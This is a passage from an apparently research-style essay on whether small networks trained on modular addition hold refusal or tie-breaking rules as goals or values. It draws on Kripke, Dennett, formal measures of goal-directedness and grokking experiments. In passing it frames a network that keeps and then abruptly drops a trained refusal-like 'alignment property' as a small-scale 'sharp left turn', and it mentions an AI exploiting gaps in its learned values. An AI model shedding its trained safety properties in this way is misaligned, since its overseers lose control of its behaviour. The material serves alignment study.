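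The link to feelings is hard to apply to any AI system, so it does not help to decide whether a small network is a good stand-in for a large one, but breadth does. The refusal rule concerns ten particular symbols in one kind of question, so by Schwartz's distinction it is more like a norm than a value. It covers many cases, but they are all alike. A person who values honesty can apply it to forms of communication that did not exist when they learned it. The network accepts only pairs of numbers from a list of 97, so there is no comparable new situation in which it could apply the rule.

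It also matters whether the rule has a purpose that could guide the network in new cases. Suppose 50 + 61 is forbidden because someone could misuse the answer, 14. A network that valued preventing this should also hesitate over 49 + 62, which has the same answer, but the refusal rule requires it to answer. Ngo and colleagues discuss a similar gap in larger systems, which they call the nearest unblocked strategy problem. An AI that had learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible might find strategies that fit its own idea of honesty but not ours. The adding network wouldn't exploit its gap, because nothing in it is trying to obtain 14.

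The last requirement is conflict with other standards. In the simplest design, nothing conflicts with the refusal, because the only required output for 50 + 61 is "no answer". If the network learned all the sums before the refusals, it might still tend to output 14. But if the refusal always overrides the sum, the network isn't weighing one against the other, and a refusal that sometimes fails may just be poorly learned. To say that the network weighs them, we would want the outcome to depend on how much is at stake on each side.

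A researcher could build a very small version of this. After learning all the sums, the network learns to refuse sums containing 10 or 20, with some exceptions. It must answer 10 + 7 (7 outweighs 10), refuse 20 + 7 (20 outweighs 7) and answer 20 + 8 (8 outweighs 20). The researcher leaves 10 + 8 out of this second stage of training and tests it afterwards. If the network has learned that some numbers count for more than others, it should answer 18, because 8 outweighs 20, which outweighs 7, which outweighs 10. If it has memorized the exceptions, it should refuse, as it does for most sums containing 10. An answer of 18 would be some evidence of weighing, though only within a single kind of situation.

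### Addition, "quaddition" and refusal

Even the claim that a network follows the refusal rule, as distinct from giving the outputs it requires, is open to a philosophical challenge. Saul Kripke raised it in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that they should have said 5, because by "plus" they had always meant a different operation, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives its definition:

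- x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every calculation this person has done fits quus as well as plus. Kripke thinks the sceptic's suggestion that the person meant quus is crazy but not logically impossible, and asks which fact about the person makes it false.

The refusal rule has the same form as quus. It gives the ordinary sum modulo 97 if neither number is forbidden, and "no answer" otherwise. If a researcher trains a network on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs, as Manir and Rupa did, each of the other 7,527 could have any of 98 outputs. That leaves 98 to the power 7,527 complete tables (a number with almost 15,000 digits) that fit the training data equally well. The network's inductive bias favours some of these tables over others.

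Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 with 12, 14, 16 acts in accordance with both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 16, then add 3". They follow one of these rules, rather than merely act in accordance with it, only if the rule guides them and determines whether their next number is right or wrong. Kripke's challenge is to say what following a rule in this sense consists in.

A natural reply is that a person means addition by "plus" if they are disposed to answer with the sum, including for questions nobody has asked yet. This reply suits a neural network particularly well, because its weights determine what it would output for every possible question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three objections that Kripke raises to the dispositional reply.

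One objection is that our dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many numbers, most of them too large for anyone to grasp. The network partly escapes this objection because a researcher can run all 9,409 pairs and see what it does on each. But "refuse these ten numbers" and "refuse multiples of ten" require the same output for every pair. They first differ at 100, and the network has no symbol for 100. The outputs therefore cannot show whether the network follows a list or a general principle, and that difference is what matters for a value.

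Kripke also objects that people make systematic errors. Someone who forgets to carry may always answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their dispositions determined what they meant, they would have to mean some other operation, and 28 would be correct. Suppose, similarly, that a network refuses 1,800 of the 1,840 forbidden pairs and adds the other 40. We might say that it follows the refusal rule imperfectly, or that it perfectly follows a rule with 40 exceptions. Calling the 40 answers mistakes relies on the researcher's assumption about which rule applies. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2012) discusses Kripke's version of this point for machines, which is that we can say a machine has malfunctioned only if we assume which function it was supposed to compute.

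The remaining objection is that dispositions concern what someone would answer, whereas a rule concerns what they should answer. A person who notices the missing carry can change their answer from 28 to 38 and explain why. The adding network cannot compare its output with the rule and revise that output.

Philosophers have tried to rescue the dispositional view. Jared Warren proposes that someone means addition if, in normal situations, they are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases. Critics reply that such a person could still mean something else and be consistently mistaken. David Lewis instead argued that quaddition is a less natural thing to mean, because it is "worse by a disjunction". Weight decay has a loosely similar effect on networks. That would explain why a network ends up with one function and not another, but it would not make the function the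 right one. Paul Boghossian also doubts that any obvious notion of naturalness applies to mathematical functions.

Kripke's argument applies equally to people, and most of us remain confident that people can add, so it should not count against the network alone. Its practical lesson is that outputs on a fixed set of questions don't settle which rule, if any, produced them. A researcher who wants to say more needs a wider range of questions or evidence from inside the network.

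### The case for being lenient

These requirements may be too strict. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system's inner workings matter less than whether we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He calls this approach the intentional stance. We work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way really does have beliefs and desires. He even speaks of a thermostat's beliefs about the temperature. Shah and colleagues cite the intentional stance as the inspiration for their definition of a goal.

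This gives a defender of output rules a good argument. The statement "the network wants to avoid these ten numbers" correctly predicts 1,840 outputs, including many not in the training data. It is far shorter than a list of the network's weights, and anybody can use it without knowing how the network works. If that is enough to count as a goal, the proposed experiment studies a real goal, though a very simple one.

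But Dennett also requires the stance to give us predictive power we didn't already have. He considers a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but we already knew that. The network is a less extreme case, because attributing to it a desire to avoid the listed numbers does predict its refusals on new pairs. However, the rule "it outputs 'no answer' if either number is on the list" is just as short and predicts them just as well. Adding that the network wants to avoid the numbers yields no further predictions.

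Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that we may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal that gets food in many different ways, in response to many different signs, meets this condition. An animal that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical does not, because one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement already explain its behaviour. The refusal rule is much like this tentacle-waving, but with ten stimuli instead of one. "Prefer even" involves many different outputs, but when each output is a separate symbol, nothing in the network's task makes the even ones alike.

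The adding network's symbols also share the limitation that Dennett finds in the thermostat. The same thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment, so there is little reason to say that its states are about temperature in particular. Giving it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel would make it increasingly hard to fit into any other role. The network is at the simple end of this scale, because its symbol for 50 could just as well stand for one of 97 positions on a dial without changing its refusals.

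Dennett's view therefore supports treating an output rule as a goal in roughly the sense that a thermostat has one. On this view, the network differs from a person only in degree, though the difference is very large.

The table compares a refusal rule and "prefer even" with the requirements, assuming that the network obeys its rule on every pair.

| Requirement | Refusal rule | "Prefer even" |
|---|---|---|
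| **Preference:** same choice from the same options | Only if the options mention the forbidden numbers | Met |
| **Preference:** complete ranking | Unmet | Unmet: 97 of 18,721 comparisons |
| **Preference:** consistent choices as the options change | Untested | Untested |
| **Goal:** does a task well in the test setting (Shah and colleagues) | Met, if the task counts as non-trivial | Met, if the task counts as non-trivial |
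| **Goal:** reaches an outcome despite obstacles | Unmet | Unmet |
| **Goal:** selects behaviour by predicting outcomes (Ngo and colleagues) | Unmet | Unmet |
| **Goal:** unifies otherwise unrelated behaviour (Bennett) | Unmet | Unmet |
| **Value:** applies in many kinds of situation, including new ones | Unmet | Unmet |
| **Value:** competes with other standards | Unmet unless the researcher adds a conflict | Unmet unless the researcher adds a conflict |

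## Whether formal measures can tell a rule from a goal

Some entries in this table depend on how strictly one reads a word such as "goal", and a number would leave less room for argument. Several researchers have therefore looked for a formula that calculates how goal-directed a system is from its behaviour. The obvious test is whether the system maximizes a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, but this test can't distinguish between systems because every system maximizes some utility function.

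### A utility function for every behaviour

Any system maximizes at least one utility function: the one that equals 1 whenever the system does what it would have done anyway, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards exactly those twitches.

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses this construction against a common reason for expecting advanced AI to have goals. Coherence arguments show that a system with inconsistent preferences can suffer a guaranteed loss, as the stamp collector did, and that a system with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Shah accepts the mathematics but points out that it is compatible with any behaviour, so it can't show that a system pursues a goal. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that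 coherence still pushes systems towards having goals. Even if that is right, it is a prediction about how AI will develop and can't be used to test whether a particular network has a goal.

One fix is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* lets it depend only on the state of the world at some final time, after a series of actions that each fully determine the next state. This restriction has some effect when there are several steps. Suppose a system can reach either of two rooms from both the hall and the kitchen. If it goes to the first room from the hall and the second from the kitchen, no ranking of the rooms explains both choices except indifference, which would explain any choice.

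In the adding task, the same repair either excludes every system that adds or excludes nothing. All 194 outputs are available for every question, so a system that maximized a utility function over outputs alone would give the same highest-utility output every time. If the utility function may also depend on the question, it can reward any output for each of the 9,409 questions, and then every possible table of answers maximizes some utility function.

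### How much better than guessing?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with one of degree. Building on Dennett's intentional stance, they measure how much attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision, it works as follows:

1. Choose a utility function U.
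2. Work out how a noisy maximizer of U would behave. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably.
3. Find the value of β at which the noisy maximizer best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the system's actions, and subtract the same average for a uniform guess.

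If there are n possible actions, the score of a system with policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[log p_β(action | situation)] + log n,

where p_β is the noisy maximizer's probability and E averages over what the system does. The noise allows a clumsy system to have a goal. "Maximum entropy" means that each noisy maximizer is as random as it can be while still achieving its average utility, so it builds in no assumptions about the system beyond the utility function.

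In one example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The noisy maximizer that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two moves. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the maximizer's parameter β can be negative and the measure doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. If the mouse's moves made no difference to whether it got the cheese, it would score zero.

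### Scoring the even-answer network

The network that always gives the even one of two right answers scores higher for the utility function "the even right answer" than for "any right answer". For "any right answer", the best noisy maximizer splits its probability equally between the two, so it gives 1/2 to the network's actual output. A uniform guess gives that output 1/194, so the score is ln(1/2) + ln 194 = ln 97, or about 4.57 nats. For "the even right answer", the best noisy maximizer predicts every output with certainty, and the score is ln 194, or about 5.27 nats, the highest possible with 194 outputs.

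The difference is ln 2, or exactly one bit, which is the information needed to specify which of two answers the network will give. The "preference" adds only this bit to the 6.6 bits for getting the sum right. Any other fixed way of choosing between the two answers would add the same bit, including "prefer smaller", which is ordinary modular addition. A lookup table with the same outputs would also get the same score, because the measure uses only the outputs. The measure therefore cannot distinguish the two tic-tac-toe players if they make the same moves.

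A table of random numbers that always gives the same output to the same question does equally well, scoring ln 194 for the utility function that rewards exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues recognize that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful. They therefore let the utility function depend only on things other than the system's actions, such as its position in a maze. This isn't possible for the adding network, which affects nothing except its output. They also mention penalizing complicated utility functions. That would favour "even" over a random list if we describe the outputs in ordinary arithmetic, but not if we describe them in the network's own symbols.

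An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same bias towards narrow descriptions in a task with many steps. An agent had to cross a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares to a goal region without falling off a cliff. As the researchers widened the region from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would have done well by accident. But when they searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards those squares in particular.

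The measure has a further drawback for anyone who wants to follow a preference through grokking. Suppose that before the jump the network gets 20% of the held-out questions right, and that all its outputs are already even. Afterwards it gets everything right. The scores, in nats, would be:

| Utility function | 20% right | 100% right |
|---|---|---|
| Any even output | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Any right answer | 0.42 | 4.57 |
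| The even right answer | 0.56 | 5.27 |

The preference, measured as the difference between the last two rows, grows about fivefold, from 0.13 to 0.69. Yet the first row shows no change, since the network chose the even answer every time it was right, both before and after. A researcher could report either result, but the apparent strengthening comes entirely from the network's improvement at addition.

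### Drawing rewards at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a utility function by asking where a policy is likely to have come from. One way to produce a policy is to make every choice at random. Another is to draw a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. They define goal-directedness as a ratio:

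G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random choices)

A ratio above 1 means the policy is more typical of reward maximizers. A stricter version uses sparse reward functions, in which almost all rewards are zero, so a good policy often has to account for rewards several steps ahead. There are too many reward functions to check them all, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

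The experiments used thousands of random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did so less often and tended to reach more states.

For the adding network, however, the ratio is 1 whatever outputs it gives. A random reward function gives every output to every question its own independent reward, so each output is equally likely to be the best one. Every table of answers is therefore as likely to come from a random reward function as from random choices. Sparse rewards don't change this if ties are broken at random, because the rewards are equally likely to fall on any output. "Prefer even", a refusal rule and a table of random numbers all get a ratio of 1. The argument fails when there are several steps, because an early choice determines which rewards the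 system can still reach.

Xu and Rivera also tested a looser version on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, scoring predictions on one random token per text for some copies, on ten for others and on every token for the rest. They then applied a classifier to the models' activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The classifier correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems, from the sparsest training to the densest. Sparse training evidently has a detectable effect on activations, but scoring a single token of a text is very different from rewarding a distant outcome, so the effect may have little to do with goals.

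### Is it in the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some of their objections concern odd cases, such as a mouse in a grid without cheese, or one that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. In these cases, moving at random is as good as any other way of moving. MacDermott and colleagues would normally give such a mouse a score of zero, which seems right, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the score in the black hole case depends on how one models the choice. They concede that such problems are easy to fix.

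Their objection about the level of detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its run is consistent with all three. An experimenter could swap the cheese for something else and watch what the mouse does, but the adding network has nothing to swap, so "choose the even answer" and "choose the answer that is on this list of 97 outputs" will always get the same score.

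They also object that such measures do not distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it, which was the problem in the grokking example. They describe a remedy proposed by other researchers, which is to estimate what a system is capable of and then judge how fully it uses that ability. For the tie-breaking rule, this would mean measuring what share of the network's correct answers are even. That share would be 100% both before and after the jump.

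Looking inside a system has its own difficulties, because two systems may pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms. A mouse may reliably find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. As evidence, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance. This result only weakly supports their conclusion, because the networks just sorted points into classes and so had output rules, not goals in any demanding sense. A general-purpose classifier can also miss what a more careful analysis, like that of Nanda and colleagues, would find.

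Rajcic and Søgaard think that a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They accept that such scores can be useful in practice, and suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations. The even-answer network largely supports their view, since its preference grows or stays the same depending on which utility functions we compare. But a measurement that depends on the researcher's choices can still show that the researcher is wrong. The claim that a system is trying to reach a particular place implies predictions, and in a rich enough task some of these could fail.

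### A language model finds its way through a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a claim in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. For each combination, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They then compared the model's moves with those on a shortest path.

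The model made a best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. The rate also fell from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% in the densest mazes. By themselves, these declines could mean either that the model was less directed towards the goal or that it had more trouble solving the harder grids.

Arghal and colleagues next changed the grids in ways that should not matter to a system that is trying to reach the goal. They rotated and reflected the grids, swapped rows with columns, and exchanged the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance. In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in every run.

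When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. "It is trying to reach the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete description of the model, and they had to change the task to show this.

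They also looked for an internal representation of the grid by training a small network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the model and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to check whether the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the map. On average, 57.9% of them would have been. Many apparent failures are thus consistent with a model that was heading for the goal with a mistaken map. Some of these matches are probably luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grids did, since 82.5% of moves were optimal on the maps, compared with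 about 87% on the real grids. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to how they reduced a blurred map to a single position each for the model and the goal.

A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from just before the model began its written reasoning, and 66.5% using activations from afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. The earlier activations gave better predictions for sequences of five or more moves, but even with them the probe got the first five moves all correct only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

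It is less clear that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's moves changed only when activations were replaced in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of place where the researchers had read the map, had no effect. So the map could be a by-product of whatever determines the moves.

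This study does not refute Rajcic and Søgaard, because the researchers chose the goal, stated it in the prompt and decided what the probes should look for. But their evidence at least partly distinguishes a system that has the wrong goal from one that is confused about where things are, which no score for the adding network could do. The conclusion "cannot be measured objectively" is fair for a single-step task but seems too strong for one in which the claim about the goal can turn out to be false.

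### What the task has to provide

No general solution exists yet. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still need a mathematical definition of goals and beliefs that would let them measure both. In the meantime, a researcher can choose a task that gives the existing measures something to detect.

A researcher could give the adding network such a task that still uses only arithmetic. The network would see the current position of a 97-position dial and a target position, turn the dial by 1, 5 or 20 positions, see the new position, and repeat until it reached the target. The utility function could then depend only on the final position, so an arbitrary table of turns would no longer get the top score automatically. The researcher could also move the dial partway through the task. A network that had learned a fixed sequence of turns would then miss the target, while one that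 steered towards it would correct its course.

Even this would not show that the network plans. There are 97 × 97 combinations of position and target, the same 9,409 as before, and a table listing the best turn for each would be enough to recover from any nudge. That table would fail if a turn were blocked, but a larger table could cover blocked turns too. The network would also need some training with blocked turns to learn the symbol for them. Success on held-out combinations would make pure memorization unlikely, but the network might still have learned a formula that computes a turn directly from position and target, without predicting where the turn will lead.

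Such a formula would show the persistence that Lee and McShea look for in a goal, but not the prediction of outcomes that Ngo and colleagues require. If a task is small enough for a researcher to check every case, a lookup table could produce the same outputs, so the outputs alone can't show whether the network predicts anything. To find out, the researcher would have to look for the predicted position inside the network, alter it and see whether the next turn changes to match.

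## What happens to an output rule when a network groks

No published experiment follows an output rule through grokking, so the nearest evidence comes from networks trained on modular arithmetic with some deliberately wrong answers. Those answers amount to a crude output rule because they require the network to give something other than the sum for a list of questions.

### Sixteen hundred wrong answers

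In the experiment mentioned earlier, Doshi and colleagues trained on about half of the table for addition modulo 97, with random answers for 35% of the training examples, or about 1,650. They trained the same kind of network with increasingly strong weight decay.

| Weight decay | Random answers in the training data | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Network gives nearly all of them | Nearly all right |
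| 5 | Network gives some and replaces others with the true sum | Nearly all right |
| 15 | Network gives the true sum instead | Nearly all right |
| 20 | Network gives neither | Right at first, then no better than chance |

With enough weight decay, the network first fitted all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and grokked addition. Its training accuracy then dropped abruptly from 100% to about 65%, while its test accuracy stayed near 100%. If the wrong answers had been the "alignment property" in the proposed experiment, this would have looked like a small-scale sharp left turn, because the network would have kept the property through grokking and then abruptly lost it while still adding almost perfectly.

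To find out what had changed inside the network, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. Any list of 97 weights is a sum of waves of different frequencies. If A_k is the strength of the wave with frequency k, their measure is

ΣA_k⁴ / (ΣA_k²)²,

which is 1 for a single wave and 1/97 if all the waves are equally strong. Without weight decay, the neurons formed two clusters. The deletion test mentioned earlier showed that the periodic neurons did the sums and the others stored the wrong answers. At a weight decay of 15, almost all the neurons were periodic.

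The two mechanisms compete on each wrongly labelled question. The network's scores for such a question peaked at both the true sum and the wrong label, and stronger weight decay lowered the wrong peak relative to the true one. At an intermediate weight decay of 5, deleting periodic neurons made the network give more of the wrong labels, because the true sums then competed less strongly.

A network can stop following a rule while it still contains much of what it would need to follow it. Batch normalization, which rescales neurons' outputs during training, also made networks replace memorized wrong answers with true sums. It did this by reducing the output of the memorizing neurons, which remained in the network.

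These results depend on the training method. Doshi and colleagues mostly trained their networks to minimize squared error. With the standard classification loss, the networks dropped the wrong answers and kept the addition only within a narrow range of weight decay. Power and colleagues did not see networks drop the wrong answers. They replaced up to 3,000 training answers with answers to other questions, and every network reached 100% accuracy on its training data at some point. At Power and colleagues' usual settings, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step, compared with 15% per step at Doshi and colleagues' setting of 15. This probably explains much of the difference in results, although the networks differed too.

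### When most of the labels are wrong

A network can also learn the general method without showing it in its answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks with 17 to 4,097 neurons on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training labels wrong. Once a network was large enough to fit every label, making it larger generally improved its test accuracy or left it unchanged. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to fit every label.

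When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the networks did badly on test questions. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's output weights and the same wave in its input weights. The filtered networks got nearly all the test questions right. The removed parts, run as a separate network, mostly reproduced the wrong answers. In a transformer, a similar filter that kept 20 frequencies in the final layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut the share of wrong answers the network reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

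Deleting whole neurons helped much less than filtering frequencies. Liu and Lu conclude that the general method is spread across the network and entangled with what the network has memorized, so the clear division that Doshi and colleagues found may not exist in other networks.

They also found that networks learned the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones at the very start of training. The same happened with images of handwritten digits when 5% of the labels were wrong. After one pass through the data, the network reproduced 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the right ones, but after two passes the figures were 6.5% and 46.3%. Reproducing training labels early in training is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a general rule.

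### The cost of storing exceptions

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain grokking by how large the weights are that each mechanism needs. They call a mechanism efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. To measure the efficiency of memorization, they trained networks on entirely random labels, which leave nothing else to learn. For the general method, they used networks trained on so much of the table that over 95% of the strength of their scores came from the clock method. The weights needed for memorization grew with the number of examples, while those needed for the general method stayed the same size.

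Above some critical number of training examples, the general method is therefore more efficient than memorizing. If the network also learns the general method more slowly than it memorizes, it groks. In a simplified simulation, the delay before generalizing disappeared when the network learned both at the same speed.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn this idea into a formula for the delay between memorizing and generalizing:

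delay ∝ (1/γ) × log(squared weight size after memorizing / squared weight size after grokking),

where γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. In modular arithmetic, the ratio in the brackets ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. In a different task, sparse parity, the weights were larger at the end of training than when the network had memorized the data, and none of 15 runs showed a delay. The theory makes a difference in weight size necessary for any delay, which fits awkwardly with the networks that grokked without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a similar but weaker effect in those cases.

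Wrong labels add a complication. On clean data, switching to the general method costs no training accuracy, but if some labels are wrong, dropping them increases the training error. Training roughly minimizes

training error + (α/2) × (size of the weights)²,

where α is the strength of weight decay. From this we can derive a condition for the exceptions to disappear: α/2 times the saving in squared weight size must exceed the increase in training error. This would explain why the outcome for Doshi and colleagues depended so much on the strength of weight decay.

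Theoretical work gives a similar result. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) label a share 1 − ε of examples by a simple rule and the remaining share ε at random. The trained model must apply the rule to new examples and also memorize the random labels. A simple linear model cannot do both well. More flexible models can, but they memorize fewer of the random labels when the penalty on weights is stronger.

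For models trained on squared error, Farné and colleagues could calculate how much flexibility is ideal. If μ₁ measures the linear part of the model's response and μ⋆ the nonlinear part, the model learns the rule as well as any model of this type can, and still remembers every coin toss, when

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

If a fifth of the labels are random, this ratio is about 1.45. When the nonlinear part is smaller, the penalty that is best for learning the rule keeps the model from memorizing some of the random labels. If it is larger, the model memorizes them all but learns the rule less well. In experiments with images, networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off. A network can therefore generalize and still keep exceptions, especially if it has spare capacity.

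### How refusals differ from random wrong answers

Random wrong answers are most like a random list of questions to refuse, but they are spread over many different answers, whereas every refusal gives the same one. Suppose 80% of the training questions have wrong answers, as in Liu and Lu's hardest case. Each particular wrong answer has a share of only about 0.7%, compared with 20% for the true sum, so a network that ignores the exceptions should still favour the true sum on a new question. If the same 80% of questions were refusals, "no answer" would be the best guess for every new question, and the network would refuse them all even if it had learned to add. This problem should not arise in the earlier example, where 19.6% of questions are refusals.

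A refusal rule based on ten forbidden numbers is also much simpler than a list of questions to refuse. Specifying which ten of the 97 numbers to refuse takes about 44 bits. Specifying an arbitrary list of 1,840 of the 9,409 questions takes about 6,700 bits, or about 18,800 if each also gets its own random wrong answer. Bits are not the same as weight size, so these figures show only which rules should be easier to store. A random list of refusals should survive somewhat stronger weight decay than random wrong answers, and the ten-number rule should survive much stronger weight decay than either.

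### Predictions for each rule

We inferred the table's predictions for each rule from the theory and experiments above, and nobody has tested them directly. They assume that weight decay is not so strong that the network also forgets how to add.

| Rule | What the labels show | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse ten numbers | The rule throughout training | Network learns it early and keeps it |
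| Refuse a random list of questions | The list throughout training | Network keeps it under weak weight decay and drops it under strong weight decay |
| "Prefer even" | The rule throughout training | Network learns it together with addition |
| "Give the ordinary sum" | The rule throughout training | Network keeps it if it finds a general method |
| Refuse ten numbers | The rule at first, then no forbidden numbers | Refusals fade |
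| "Prefer even" | The rule at first, then either answer accepted | Preference mostly lasts |

Refusing ten numbers should be easier to learn than adding. The network only has to raise the score of "no answer" whenever one of them appears, whatever the other number is. Each forbidden number appears in many training questions, always with the same label. The network would probably start refusing forbidden numbers in new questions well before it could add. Grokking should not disrupt these refusals, because no other mechanism produces the required outputs more efficiently.

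For "prefer even", the renaming argument from earlier gives a firmer prediction, because the rule is ordinary addition with different names for the answers. If the labels were instead even for a random 80% of questions and odd for the rest, the odd labels would be exceptions. Strong weight decay could remove them, and the network would then give the even answer every time.

"Give the ordinary sum" is harder to predict, because a rule that is short to write down may still be hard for a network to find. The networks that Power and colleagues trained never generalized on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within the allotted training time, even with 95% of the table as training data. But they did generalize on the mixture of division and subtraction, so a rule that depends on the operands can still be learned. If the network finds no general way to tell whether two numbers add up to 97 or more, it will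 have to memorize that part of the answer.

Very strong weight decay can also destroy the arithmetic. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with all labels correct and a range of learning rates and weight decay strengths. In its examples, weight decay shrank the weights by about 0.003% per step in a network that only memorized, 0.03% in one that grokked and 0.18% in one that learned its training data and then forgot it. To show that a rule is especially fragile, a researcher would have to find a setting at which the rule fails but the arithmetic survives.

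### After the rule leaves the labels

A network can lose an ability even if no training example contradicts it. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table for addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 questions, and then continued training on a small part of it, with all the answers still correct. With few enough examples, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on the other questions fell close to zero. With 800 to 1,000 examples, some kept an accuracy of about 70%. Varma and colleagues call this loss of accuracy "ungrokking". The final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as their theory predicts when the memorizing and generalizing mechanisms both fit the remaining data.

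A refusal rule should be at least as vulnerable if the researcher stops showing the network forbidden numbers, because weight decay then shrinks those numbers' input vectors. Even if the researcher freezes these vectors, other weights could still change. Training on each permitted sum also slightly lowers the score of "no answer". This effect becomes very weak once the network rarely refuses permitted sums, so it is unclear whether it would undo the refusals of sums with forbidden numbers.

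A tie-breaking rule should last longer, because training reinforces whichever acceptable answer the network already favours. With the loss introduced earlier, −log P, where P is the sum of the probabilities p₁ of the even answer and p₂ of the odd one, one step of training raises the two scores in proportion to

- (p₁/P) × (1 − P) for the even answer
- (p₂/P) × (1 − P) for the odd answer.

If the network gives 110 a probability of 90% and 13 a probability of 5%, training pushes up the score of 110 18 times as strongly as the score of 13. Training therefore maintains the preference even though the labels no longer require it. This calculation assumes that training can adjust each score separately, but in a real network the scores share weights. The same reasoning applies to the odd answer, so if something reversed the preference, training would maintain the reversed one.

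It also matters when the researcher starts to accept either answer. If this happens before the network has grokked, the network may have memorized the even answers without a general method for producing them. The method that forms later could keep the even answer for some sums and not for others, since each sum has its own pair of outputs. This version of the experiment has the least predictable result, so it is probably the most informative.

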